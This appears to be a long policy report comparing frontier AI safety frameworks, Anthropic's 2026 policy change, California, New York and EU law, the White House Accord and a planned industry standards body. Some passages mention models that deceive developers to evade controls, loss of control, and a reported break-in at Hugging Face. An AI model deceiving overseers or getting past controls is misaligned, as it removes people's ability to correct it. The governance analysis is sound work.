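| Google | CBRN, cyber, automated AI research, manipulation, misalignment | No wording quoted | Partly other widely available models | May adjust its security, and may make its own measures depend on what others do |
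| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber, loss of control | Risk level is acceptable for the planned type of release | Existing tools, including other frontier models | The rival's model becomes part of the comparison |
| Microsoft | CBRN, cyber, advanced autonomy | Safeguards "effectively reduce potential harms" | Tools and information now available, including open models | The rival's model becomes part of the comparison if people can get it |
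| OpenAI | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber, AI self-improvement | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Marginal risk can affect which safeguards it requires | May reduce safeguards, subject to conditions |

In five of the six frameworks, a company should wait if its model fails the test in the third column. Anthropic's framework instead lets the company's leaders accept a remaining risk that they think the benefits justify. None of the tests includes a number, so a pause depends on what a company's decision-makers consider adequate.

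A rival's behaviour can weaken the safeguards in all six, though more visibly in some than in others. Suppose a careless company releases an unprotected model that can help novices make a biological weapon, and Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, has the same ability. Under a clause like OpenAI's, Heron's developer could relax its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep stronger protections than its rival.

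The threshold in Meta's framework depends on whether a model enables "net new" outcomes, meaning harms that people could not already cause with existing tools. Read literally, this could mean that Heron doesn't cross the threshold, because the careless rival has already made the harm possible. The developer would then not have to relax a safeguard or announce anything. OpenAI's approach is safer because it requires a decision that outsiders can criticise.

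Google's policy was the most openly conditional in 2025. Google described certain safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said they would have much less social value if other companies did not adopt them. Anthropic made a similar distinction the following year.

The table also shows that members only partly agree on which risks to cover. In February 2026 the Forum counted cyber threats as a key risk in all six frameworks, but Anthropic's current policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks. Its thresholds cover two kinds of chemical and biological weapons work, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

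### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, said that its safety levels "implicitly" required the company to pause training if its models outgrew its safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the wording. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm until it had measures to keep the risk below an acceptable level, whatever its competitors were doing.

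Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, ended that unconditional promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it will promote the industry recommendations but cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer. If careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful companies can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense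 "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic also thought its old approach was too rigid. Earlier versions of its policy listed the controls that each future level of capability would require. The new version asks developers to make a strong argument that the risk is under control and leaves them to choose the method. This suits a fast-changing technology, but as Anthropic acknowledges, one company's idea of a strong argument may be very different from another's.

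In exchange, the company took on new disclosure duties. It must publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the danger from rivals' models. If it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own model adds little risk, it must analyse its competitors' models and safeguards and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

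### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Three commitments in the new policy depend on competitors. Two of them can require a delay, but only for "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. Here is how they would apply if Heron were such a model and its developer had the same policy.

| Situation | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence shows that no rival will soon have a similar model | Delay Heron as needed until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
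| Strong evidence shows that every rival with a similar model can make a strong safety argument | Delay Heron as needed until its overall protection is at least as good as theirs |
| A rival has a significantly better safeguard that the developer could add at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| At least one rival is close behind and can't show that its model is safe | No commitment to delay |

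The last row doesn't appear in the policy, but it follows from what the other rows leave out. It also describes the situation that originally worried Anthropic. An unconditional promise would have applied even in that situation, when stopping would hurt the company most.

The commitments also depend on information that a company may not have, and Anthropic admits that it will often have too little to tell which situation it is in. The Frontier Model Forum could help, because sharing information about safeguards carries much less legal risk for its members than agreeing on release dates. But "every rival" would also include any company outside the Forum with a similar model, so even complete openness among the six members might not be enough.

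After readers asked about the wording, Anthropic clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should. In the July version, the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where none of the commitments applies. A careful company may well pause in that case, but nobody can hold it to a promise only to consider pausing.

By July, Anthropic had revised the new policy four times. One revision changed the threshold for new kinds of biological or chemical weapon. In February, the threshold covered models that could significantly help threat actors such as expert teams with moderate resources. Since May, it has covered only models that could stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The later wording is more specific, and Anthropic also lowered the scale of harm required, from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable with it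 or worse. But a model that significantly helps an expert team without replacing such a specialist may no longer cross the threshold.

### The case for and against the change

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by an Anthropic employee, defends the decision. It points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It argues that people who thought the company had bound itself permanently had misunderstood the policy.

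That defence describes the text accurately, but it concedes a lot to the critics. If a company can withdraw a promise to stop when stopping becomes expensive, the promise gave the public less protection than it seemed to. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises worthless. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* is more balanced but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

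Another weakness of the collective action argument is that every company can use it. If each leading developer believes, perhaps sincerely, that it is more careful than the others and that the others will continue whatever it does, each has a reason to continue and none stops. The argument supports asking for rules that bind everyone, as Anthropic does, but it doesn't settle what a company should do while no such rules exist.

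Other members had moved in the same direction by the summer. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. One of its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost." The leaders of several companies had said they would support a slowdown, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries stopped too, on terms that everyone could verify. They did not say what would trigger such a pause, what would end it or who would judge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

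Anthropic took the same position with investors in October. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it is clear from the company's prospectus that Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company but won't slow down unless the industry does. Mowshowitz also understands the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. An unconditional promise to pause would seriously set back a company with that plan.

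### Meeting the threshold in November

On 10 November 2026, in an amended version of that filing, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

A company can reach this threshold in two ways under the July policy. The first is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. In an evaluation based on evidence from September, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, could fully automate AI research. The second way is a "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest pace it had sustained without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster acceleration.

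METR had already estimated in a separate study that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. The policy also lets Anthropic act on what it expects from future models, so the company could warn early without waiting for proof.

When the threshold is met, Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report that covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, but it does not automatically have to pause. Its plans for this stage include ambitious security projects, systematic checks of how its models behave, and logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for suspicious behaviour. The industry recommendations go further, calling for a strong argument that even a leading state could not use or steal the models to cause a catastrophe, and that even the company's chief executive could not misuse them.

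The 2025 policy also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration. If Anthropic had reached it without the required safeguards, it would have had to stop to keep its promise. In November 2026 it could continue. Public evidence suggests that neither of the new commitments to delay applied. OpenAI's best model was roughly level with Anthropic's by the middle of the month, so Anthropic had no clear lead. Strong evidence that every close competitor had its risks under control would have been hard to find.

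Eight days after the filing, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company." *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. They counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

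The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably did not all object for the same reasons. Their number is not evidence of how dangerous Anthropic's models are. But the charge of inconsistency is hard to dismiss. Anthropic would reply that a careful company does more good at the frontier than outside it. This may be true, but the public can't easily test it, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had stopped.

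### Why the change did not affect Forum membership

The Frontier Model Forum requires only that a member's safety reviews "may" delay or suspend a release. Anthropic still meets this requirement because its leaders can refuse to approve a release and two of its commitments involve delay in some circumstances.

The criterion also refers only to deployment, while Anthropic's earlier promise covered training as well. A company could therefore drop a promise to halt training without affecting its eligibility.

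A stricter criterion could require applicants to describe a result that would make them delay a model whatever their rivals did. Given how many members have weakened their pledges, some might now fail it, so their board representatives would be unlikely to vote for it.

### Who has influenced whom

The Forum took much of its vocabulary from its members' policies. Its report on thresholds uses "enabling capability threshold" as a general name for what Google calls Critical Capability Levels, Amazon calls Critical Capability Thresholds, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI called Capability Thresholds. Under its own policy, Meta looks for abilities that are essential to "enabling" a threat scenario. The Forum also borrows Meta's phrase "net new" to explain how small increases in risk can add up. The frameworks' conditional structure predates all of the Forum's guidance on them.

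There is much less evidence that the Forum's guidance has influenced company policies. Anthropic's changelog covers nine versions of its policy and doesn't credit a Forum report with any of the changes. The policy does mention "industry groups", but as a place for Anthropic to promote its own recommendations.

In June 2025, the Forum suggested that developers promise to keep up with the industry's safety standard. Eight months later, Anthropic made a similar promise in its new policy, saying it would match its competitors' overall protection if all of them could show that their most capable models were safe. But Anthropic had already said in its 2025 policy that if it relaxed its safeguards because of a rival, it would remain more cautious than that rival. So the Forum may have taken the idea from Anthropic, or both may have drawn on the same discussions.

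The Forum also said in 2025 that more uniform practices would help settle which baseline to use, but that has not visibly happened. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments but now explicitly applies one only to its threshold for new kinds of weapons.

If the people who write a company's framework also take part in the Forum's working groups, they may bring ideas back without citing a report, so readers of the framework would not see the influence. Companies could show it by noting in their changelogs which shared guidance they considered and why they followed or rejected it.

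### How companies score against their promises

Two projects have graded companies individually. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight White House commitments into a detailed scoring guide. They scored the 16 companies that had signed by 2024, using only what each had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

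A zero in that study means that a company disclosed nothing that earned a point. The company might still have had good security and kept quiet about it, as companies often do to avoid helping thieves. The low scores are therefore better evidence of poor disclosure than of broken promises, although a promise that nobody can check is of little use to the public.

The *AI Safety Index* is broader and more recent. Its 37 indicators include some voluntary commitments, but it doesn't measure compliance with a single set of promises. Researchers collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

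| Company | Forum member | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | No | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | No | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | F | F |
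| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F | F |

The best company earned a C+. The reviewers criticised frameworks that lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions. No company scored above D+ for its approach to existential risks (threats to humanity's survival).

The index allows a rough comparison of Forum members with other companies, though neither project was designed for that purpose. The four members in the index average 2.07, against 0.64 for the five non-members, and every member scored higher than every non-member. Among the original signatories of the Seoul commitments, all six Forum members had published a framework by December 2025, compared with four of the ten others.

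These gaps do not show that the Forum made its members safer. The Forum admits only companies that already publish safety guidelines and support safety research, both of which the index rewards. All four graded members also answered the institute's survey, while Z.ai was the only non-member that did, so the experts had more information about the members. The index leaves out Amazon and Microsoft. The four members it graded are also the four companies it criticised for weakening their pledges to pause.

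A better test would follow companies before and after they joined and compare them with similar companies that stayed out. Only Amazon and Meta have joined since the Forum was founded, so such a study would have just two cases.

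## How industry guidance relates to law and government oversight

Companies began writing frontier frameworks voluntarily, but in California and the European Union some of what they wrote now has legal consequences. Industry practice reaches governments by at least four routes:

- A statute can refer to it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks.
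- An official code can turn it into duties. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act lets developers of the most capable models follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act.
- An industry body can comment on a draft standard. In September 2024 the Frontier Model Forum responded to Report 800-1, draft guidance on misuse from the US standards agency NIST.
- A government can test models itself. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 told US agencies to design a way for developers to give them early access.

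Only the California law and the EU Act carry penalties.

### California enforces each company's own promises

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties, including publishing and following a frontier framework, fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its models internally.

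Those topics closely match the subjects of the Forum's reports. The legislature found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

The clause on industry-consensus best practices gives the Forum's guidance some legal relevance but little force. A developer must describe its approach to such practices but need not adopt them, and the statute does not name the Forum or define consensus. The state's Attorney General could cite the Forum's reports as evidence of what the industry agrees on, but the reports rarely set a required level, so they would be hard to breach.

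Suppose Heron's developer promises in its framework not to release the model until outside testers fail to get past its biology safeguards. If the company releases Heron while testers can still get past them, it violates the framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty. But if the company changes the promise first, it has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification, so the public might learn of the change only after Heron's release.

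The law therefore penalises companies for breaking a promise but not for withdrawing one. It may even encourage vague wording, since a company can't be penalised for something it didn't clearly promise. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause almost eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and the law did not prevent the change.

The maximum penalty under the law is $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Grounds for a penalty include failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement and breaking one's own framework, according to a California Legislature analysis. Bad publicity would probably hurt a company with billions in revenue more than the fine would.

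SB 53 also gives the state information that the public doesn't get. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The company can redact its public documents to protect trade secrets or security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years, requirements that did not govern the redactions in METR's study of Anthropic.

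### What California counts as a catastrophe

Under California's SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Forum's figure for economic damage is at least ten times higher, at tens of billions of dollars. An attack that destroyed $3 billion of property would meet California's test but might fall outside the risks for which the Forum considers frameworks especially useful.

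California's definition is narrower in other ways. The incident must involve expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, a model that evades control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack that a criminal directs with Heron's help doesn't clearly fit any of these, although help for low-skilled attackers is a central topic of the Forum's cyber report.

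The statute also specifies a baseline, which the Forum left open. It excludes information that people can already find in a substantially similar form, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model." Heron's developer could therefore defend its model's advice on weapons by showing that a textbook contains substantially similar information, but not by pointing to a careless competitor's model that offers the same advice. This partly closes the loophole that leads to risk creep, although the developer's own framework can still use a different baseline.

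A company has to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but the definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face probably doesn't qualify unless it fits that exception, since nobody has reported injuries or damage near the required scale. Ordinary law may still apply. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action accusing it of violating California's computer fraud law over the break-in.

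### New York moves closer to California

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The version that the state legislature passed in 2025 required developers to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) explains. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, preferred that approach because it would let the state act against a company that met its paperwork requirements but failed to protect the public.

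New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended version became law on 27 March 2026. Rijo notes that it uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. The amendments also replaced the ban on unreasonably risky releases with disclosure requirements much like California's. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody yet knows how strictly the office will interpret companies' frameworks.

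### The EU code gives the regulator more to inspect

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. The Act leaves the details to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to these developers.

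A company that signs the chapter promises to write a framework, define tiers of risk, decide whether each risk is acceptable, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model before putting it on the European market. Much of this resembles what companies had been doing since 2023. The chapter is firmer about outside assessment than the Forum's guidance is. A signatory must use independent evaluators unless the model is as safe as one that has already passed, or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

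The code covers four specified risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Forum does not treat manipulation as one of its main domains, though Google's framework includes it. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers large-scale effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

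Signing is voluntary, and companies can be fined for breaking the Act but not for breaking the code. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act, and the Commission has said it may ask such companies for more information. Signing therefore makes a company's dealings with the regulator more predictable.

| | Forum guidance | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU safety and security chapter |
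|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Written for frontier developers | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | The same thresholds | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Severe harm | Serious harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Close to California's definition | No minimum figure |
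| Deadline for reporting incidents | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | Advice | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties began in August 2025; the power to fine began in August 2026 |

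A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined €600 million in Europe, hundreds of times California's maximum for one violation.

All three legal texts leave the most important decision to the company, so Heron's developer still chooses its own capability thresholds and decides how much remaining risk is acceptable. The EU regulator can challenge the developer's reasoning, but its review starts from the thresholds and risk level the developer chose.

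### Who signed the EU code

Five of the Forum's six members were among the first to sign the code in August 2025. The sixth, Meta, refused. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Among companies outside the Forum, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Mistral signed the whole code, although it had not published a frontier framework by the end of 2025.

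Meta's refusal to sign the code shows that Forum membership does not guarantee that a company will accept similar duties from a regulator. Meta had a framework, took part in the Forum's work and had signed the Seoul commitments. It objected to the code as a whole, which also has chapters on copyright and transparency, so its refusal does not prove that it rejected the safety measures. But a company that objected only to the other chapters could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did.

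### What the Forum tells governments

The Frontier Model Forum has sent the US government five public comments:

| Date | Subject |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | NIST's draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models |
| December 2024 | Safety of chemical and biological AI models |
| March 2025 | The Trump administration's AI Action Plan |
| September 2025 | NIST's outline of a standard for testing and evaluating AI |
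| March 2026 | Security of AI agents, for CAISI |

The Forum also joined the consortium of the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, as a founding member in February 2024. Four of the five comments concern technical questions that the Forum's members know well. The fifth, on the Action Plan, responded to the administration's question about what its AI policy should be.

Comments like these are the least visible of the four routes. If NIST adopts a definition that the Forum suggested, that definition can end up in government contracts, company policies and perhaps state law, since SB 53 requires developers to address national standards. Readers of the final standard may never learn where the wording came from, although they can compare the public comments with what NIST publishes.

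Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified to a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026, two days after President Trump signed the executive order on early access. His main technical point was that the latest models' cyber abilities followed a long-standing trend. In early 2025, for instance, researchers forecast that scores on a software engineering benchmark would rise from about 60% to 87% within roughly a year. The leading models scored about 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic reported 93% for its newer model Mythos. He concluded that policymakers should not have been surprised and should treat their surprise as a "wake-up call."

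He also warned that many public cyber benchmarks were becoming too easy to reveal differences between models, and asked for sustained investment in harder ones. He urged security teams to build on familiar controls, such as restricting access and monitoring systems, instead of starting over. Officials without a technical background could use this advice whatever their views on regulation.

### Where advice ends and lobbying begins

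US law defines lobbying mainly by the form of the communication. The Lobbying Disclosure Act does not count testimony to a congressional committee or replies to a published request for comments as lobbying contacts. The Forum's public comments and testimony are therefore consistent with its policy against lobbying, whatever they recommend.

A more useful distinction is between telling officials how to do something and telling them whether to do it. "This benchmark no longer separates strong models from weak ones" is technical advice. Meserole's preference for existing channels over new ones is a choice about government, even though his reason was practical: he said building on trusted relationships is faster. He also wanted agencies to clarify when the public could obtain information that companies share voluntarily. The answer matters to companies and to journalists and researchers who might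 want the information.

A factual statement can also serve the speaker's interests. Meserole said that efforts to protect American infrastructure would be ineffective unless the country also dealt with adversarial distillation. The danger is real, but distillation also threatens his members' income, and a committee that concentrates on foreign copying has less time to ask about the members' own safeguards. The subcommittee's chairman, Andy Ogles, had already raised the danger of foreign copies in his opening statement, before Meserole spoke (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

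A Google vice president testified alongside Meserole, so members can reach Congress both directly and through the Forum. This is legal and common among trade associations, but officials should not treat agreement between a member and the Forum as independent confirmation. The Forum could help by marking in its comments which recommendations would save its members money or spare them new duties.

### CAISI and the June executive order

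The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department. It tests models before release by agreement with their developers and cannot compel a company to take part. Rijo reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that red teaming with partners, including CAISI and its British counterpart, had taken 5,000 hours in total.

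Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), moved part of this work towards the intelligence agencies. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models." The order does not mention CAISI by name, and it gives the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, only a consulting role in this part of the work.

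Under the order's voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can then jointly choose which partners get early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models. The test for whether a model is covered concerns only cyber abilities, so a model that could help novices make a biological weapon would not be covered for that reason alone.

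The law firm Skadden wrote in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that the order's voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. It advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days when planning releases.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), White House officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models. Security experts said such a guarantee might be impossible. After two weeks of negotiation, the department restored access to one of the models, Mythos 5, for a limited group. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, later described the result as a de facto licensing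 system.

The Forum has declined to set a shared minimum standard for safeguards. Such a standard would have given officials a figure to adopt or criticise, but they began instead by demanding perfect safeguards.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. It runs to fewer than 400 words, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, assign internal teams to oversee them, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee review the results. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and stop models from hacking other systems in unintended ways.

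Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties. Musk, who signed it, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework." The text instead has each company hire its own auditor, but as Musk's remark suggests, there is no outside authority.

The Accord's companies overlap only partly with the Forum's members.

| Company | Forum member | Among the first to sign the EU safety and security chapter | Signed the Accord |
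|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| SpaceX (xAI) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the three companies planning SAFA, are the only ones in all three columns. Amazon and Microsoft attended the White House meeting but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Microsoft's missing signature matters because the company develops its own models and owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

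Stan also relays reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, proposed the Accord to Trump and then drafted it. If the reports are correct, Meta, which refused a European code backed by fines, wrote an American code that has no fines. Zuckerberg described the Accord as a start and not the only thing the companies would do.

The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Andrew Ferguson, who also chairs the FTC, is one of the vice chairs.

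On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

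These dates make the Accord easier to check. By January, anyone can ask a company for its auditor's name. But the companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work. A company can also meet the second deadline with weak standards, because the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* refers to "minimum internal standards" and sets no common level. Companies may also appoint auditors a month before they have the standards to be audited against. A shared standard would solve this problem, and the Forum already has much of the material for one, but two Forum members are outside the Accord and two Accord companies are outside the Forum.

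### Three proposals in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. None of the three would override stronger state laws. By contrast, a House draft from June, described by Tech Policy Press, would have suspended the frontier safety laws of California,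 New York and Illinois for three years.

### Whether voluntary work leads to law or delays it

California offers the best evidence that voluntary work makes later legislation easier. Companies had been publishing frontier frameworks for two years, so the state's legislators did not have to invent them. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, said that it made the companies' voluntary commitments legally enforceable, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. A company that already had a framework could support the bill without changing much, and Anthropic did. The drafters of the EU code also had existing frameworks to learn from when they turned the AI Act's general duties into specific steps.

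The Accord's last paragraph allows for the same path, saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, told AFP that he doubted self-regulation could prevent further incidents, but that companies cannot simply ignore such codes while demands for regulation grow. A company that has said publicly that it will hire an auditor will find it harder to argue that a law requiring one is unworkable.

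The evidence that industry guidance delays legislation is strongest in Washington. Duball calls the Accord a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose. On the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). An administration that doesn't want a law can point to a pledge and say it has dealt with the problem.

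Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies that signed the accord were already taking some of the steps they pledged, or had promised them before. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI told President Biden that independent experts would help test their systems. More than three years later, the same four companies promised to hire an outside auditor. An audit of a company's controls goes further than a test of one model, so this is some progress, but it is slow given how much the technology has changed since 2023.

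Voluntary practice can also limit what a law requires. As SB 53 moved through the legislature, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, restricted some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, and removed companies' assessments of internal models from public disclosure, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York then dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases and moved towards California's version. Lawmakers may have had good reasons for each change, and the record does not show that voluntary frameworks caused them. But the duty to disclose, which leading companies had already accepted, survived most easily.

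It is hard to know what would have happened without the voluntary work. Congress was at an impasse before the Accord, and House Speaker Mike Johnson described consensus on AI legislation as "elusive", so the Accord may not have delayed any bill that was about to pass. California and New York passed laws despite the Seoul commitments, and the EU had agreed its Act before most companies had a framework. Voluntary practice therefore seems to have influenced what these laws contain more than whether they passed.

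That influence still matters because gaps in industry practice carry over into the laws. The companies never agreed on an acceptable level of risk, and California, New York and the EU haven't set one either. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes letting federal agencies turn the best practices that emerge from industry commitments into formal standards and hold companies to them. An agency with that power could start from the Forum's reports and set the acceptable level of risk itself.

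## The plan for an industry body that sets and enforces standards

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found their own industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), rather than wait for Congress to create an agency. SAFA would set safety standards for companies that build the most advanced AI models. The three companies are modeling it on FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. But FINRA's power comes from federal law, and they intend to start SAFA without such a law.

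### How a plan for federal oversight became a private one

In April 2026, Mark Thomas, who studied AI governance at Harvard Law School, proposed a federally supervised FINRA for AI (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). Google took up the idea in June, and its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) describes an industry-funded regulator whose decisions a federal agency could veto.

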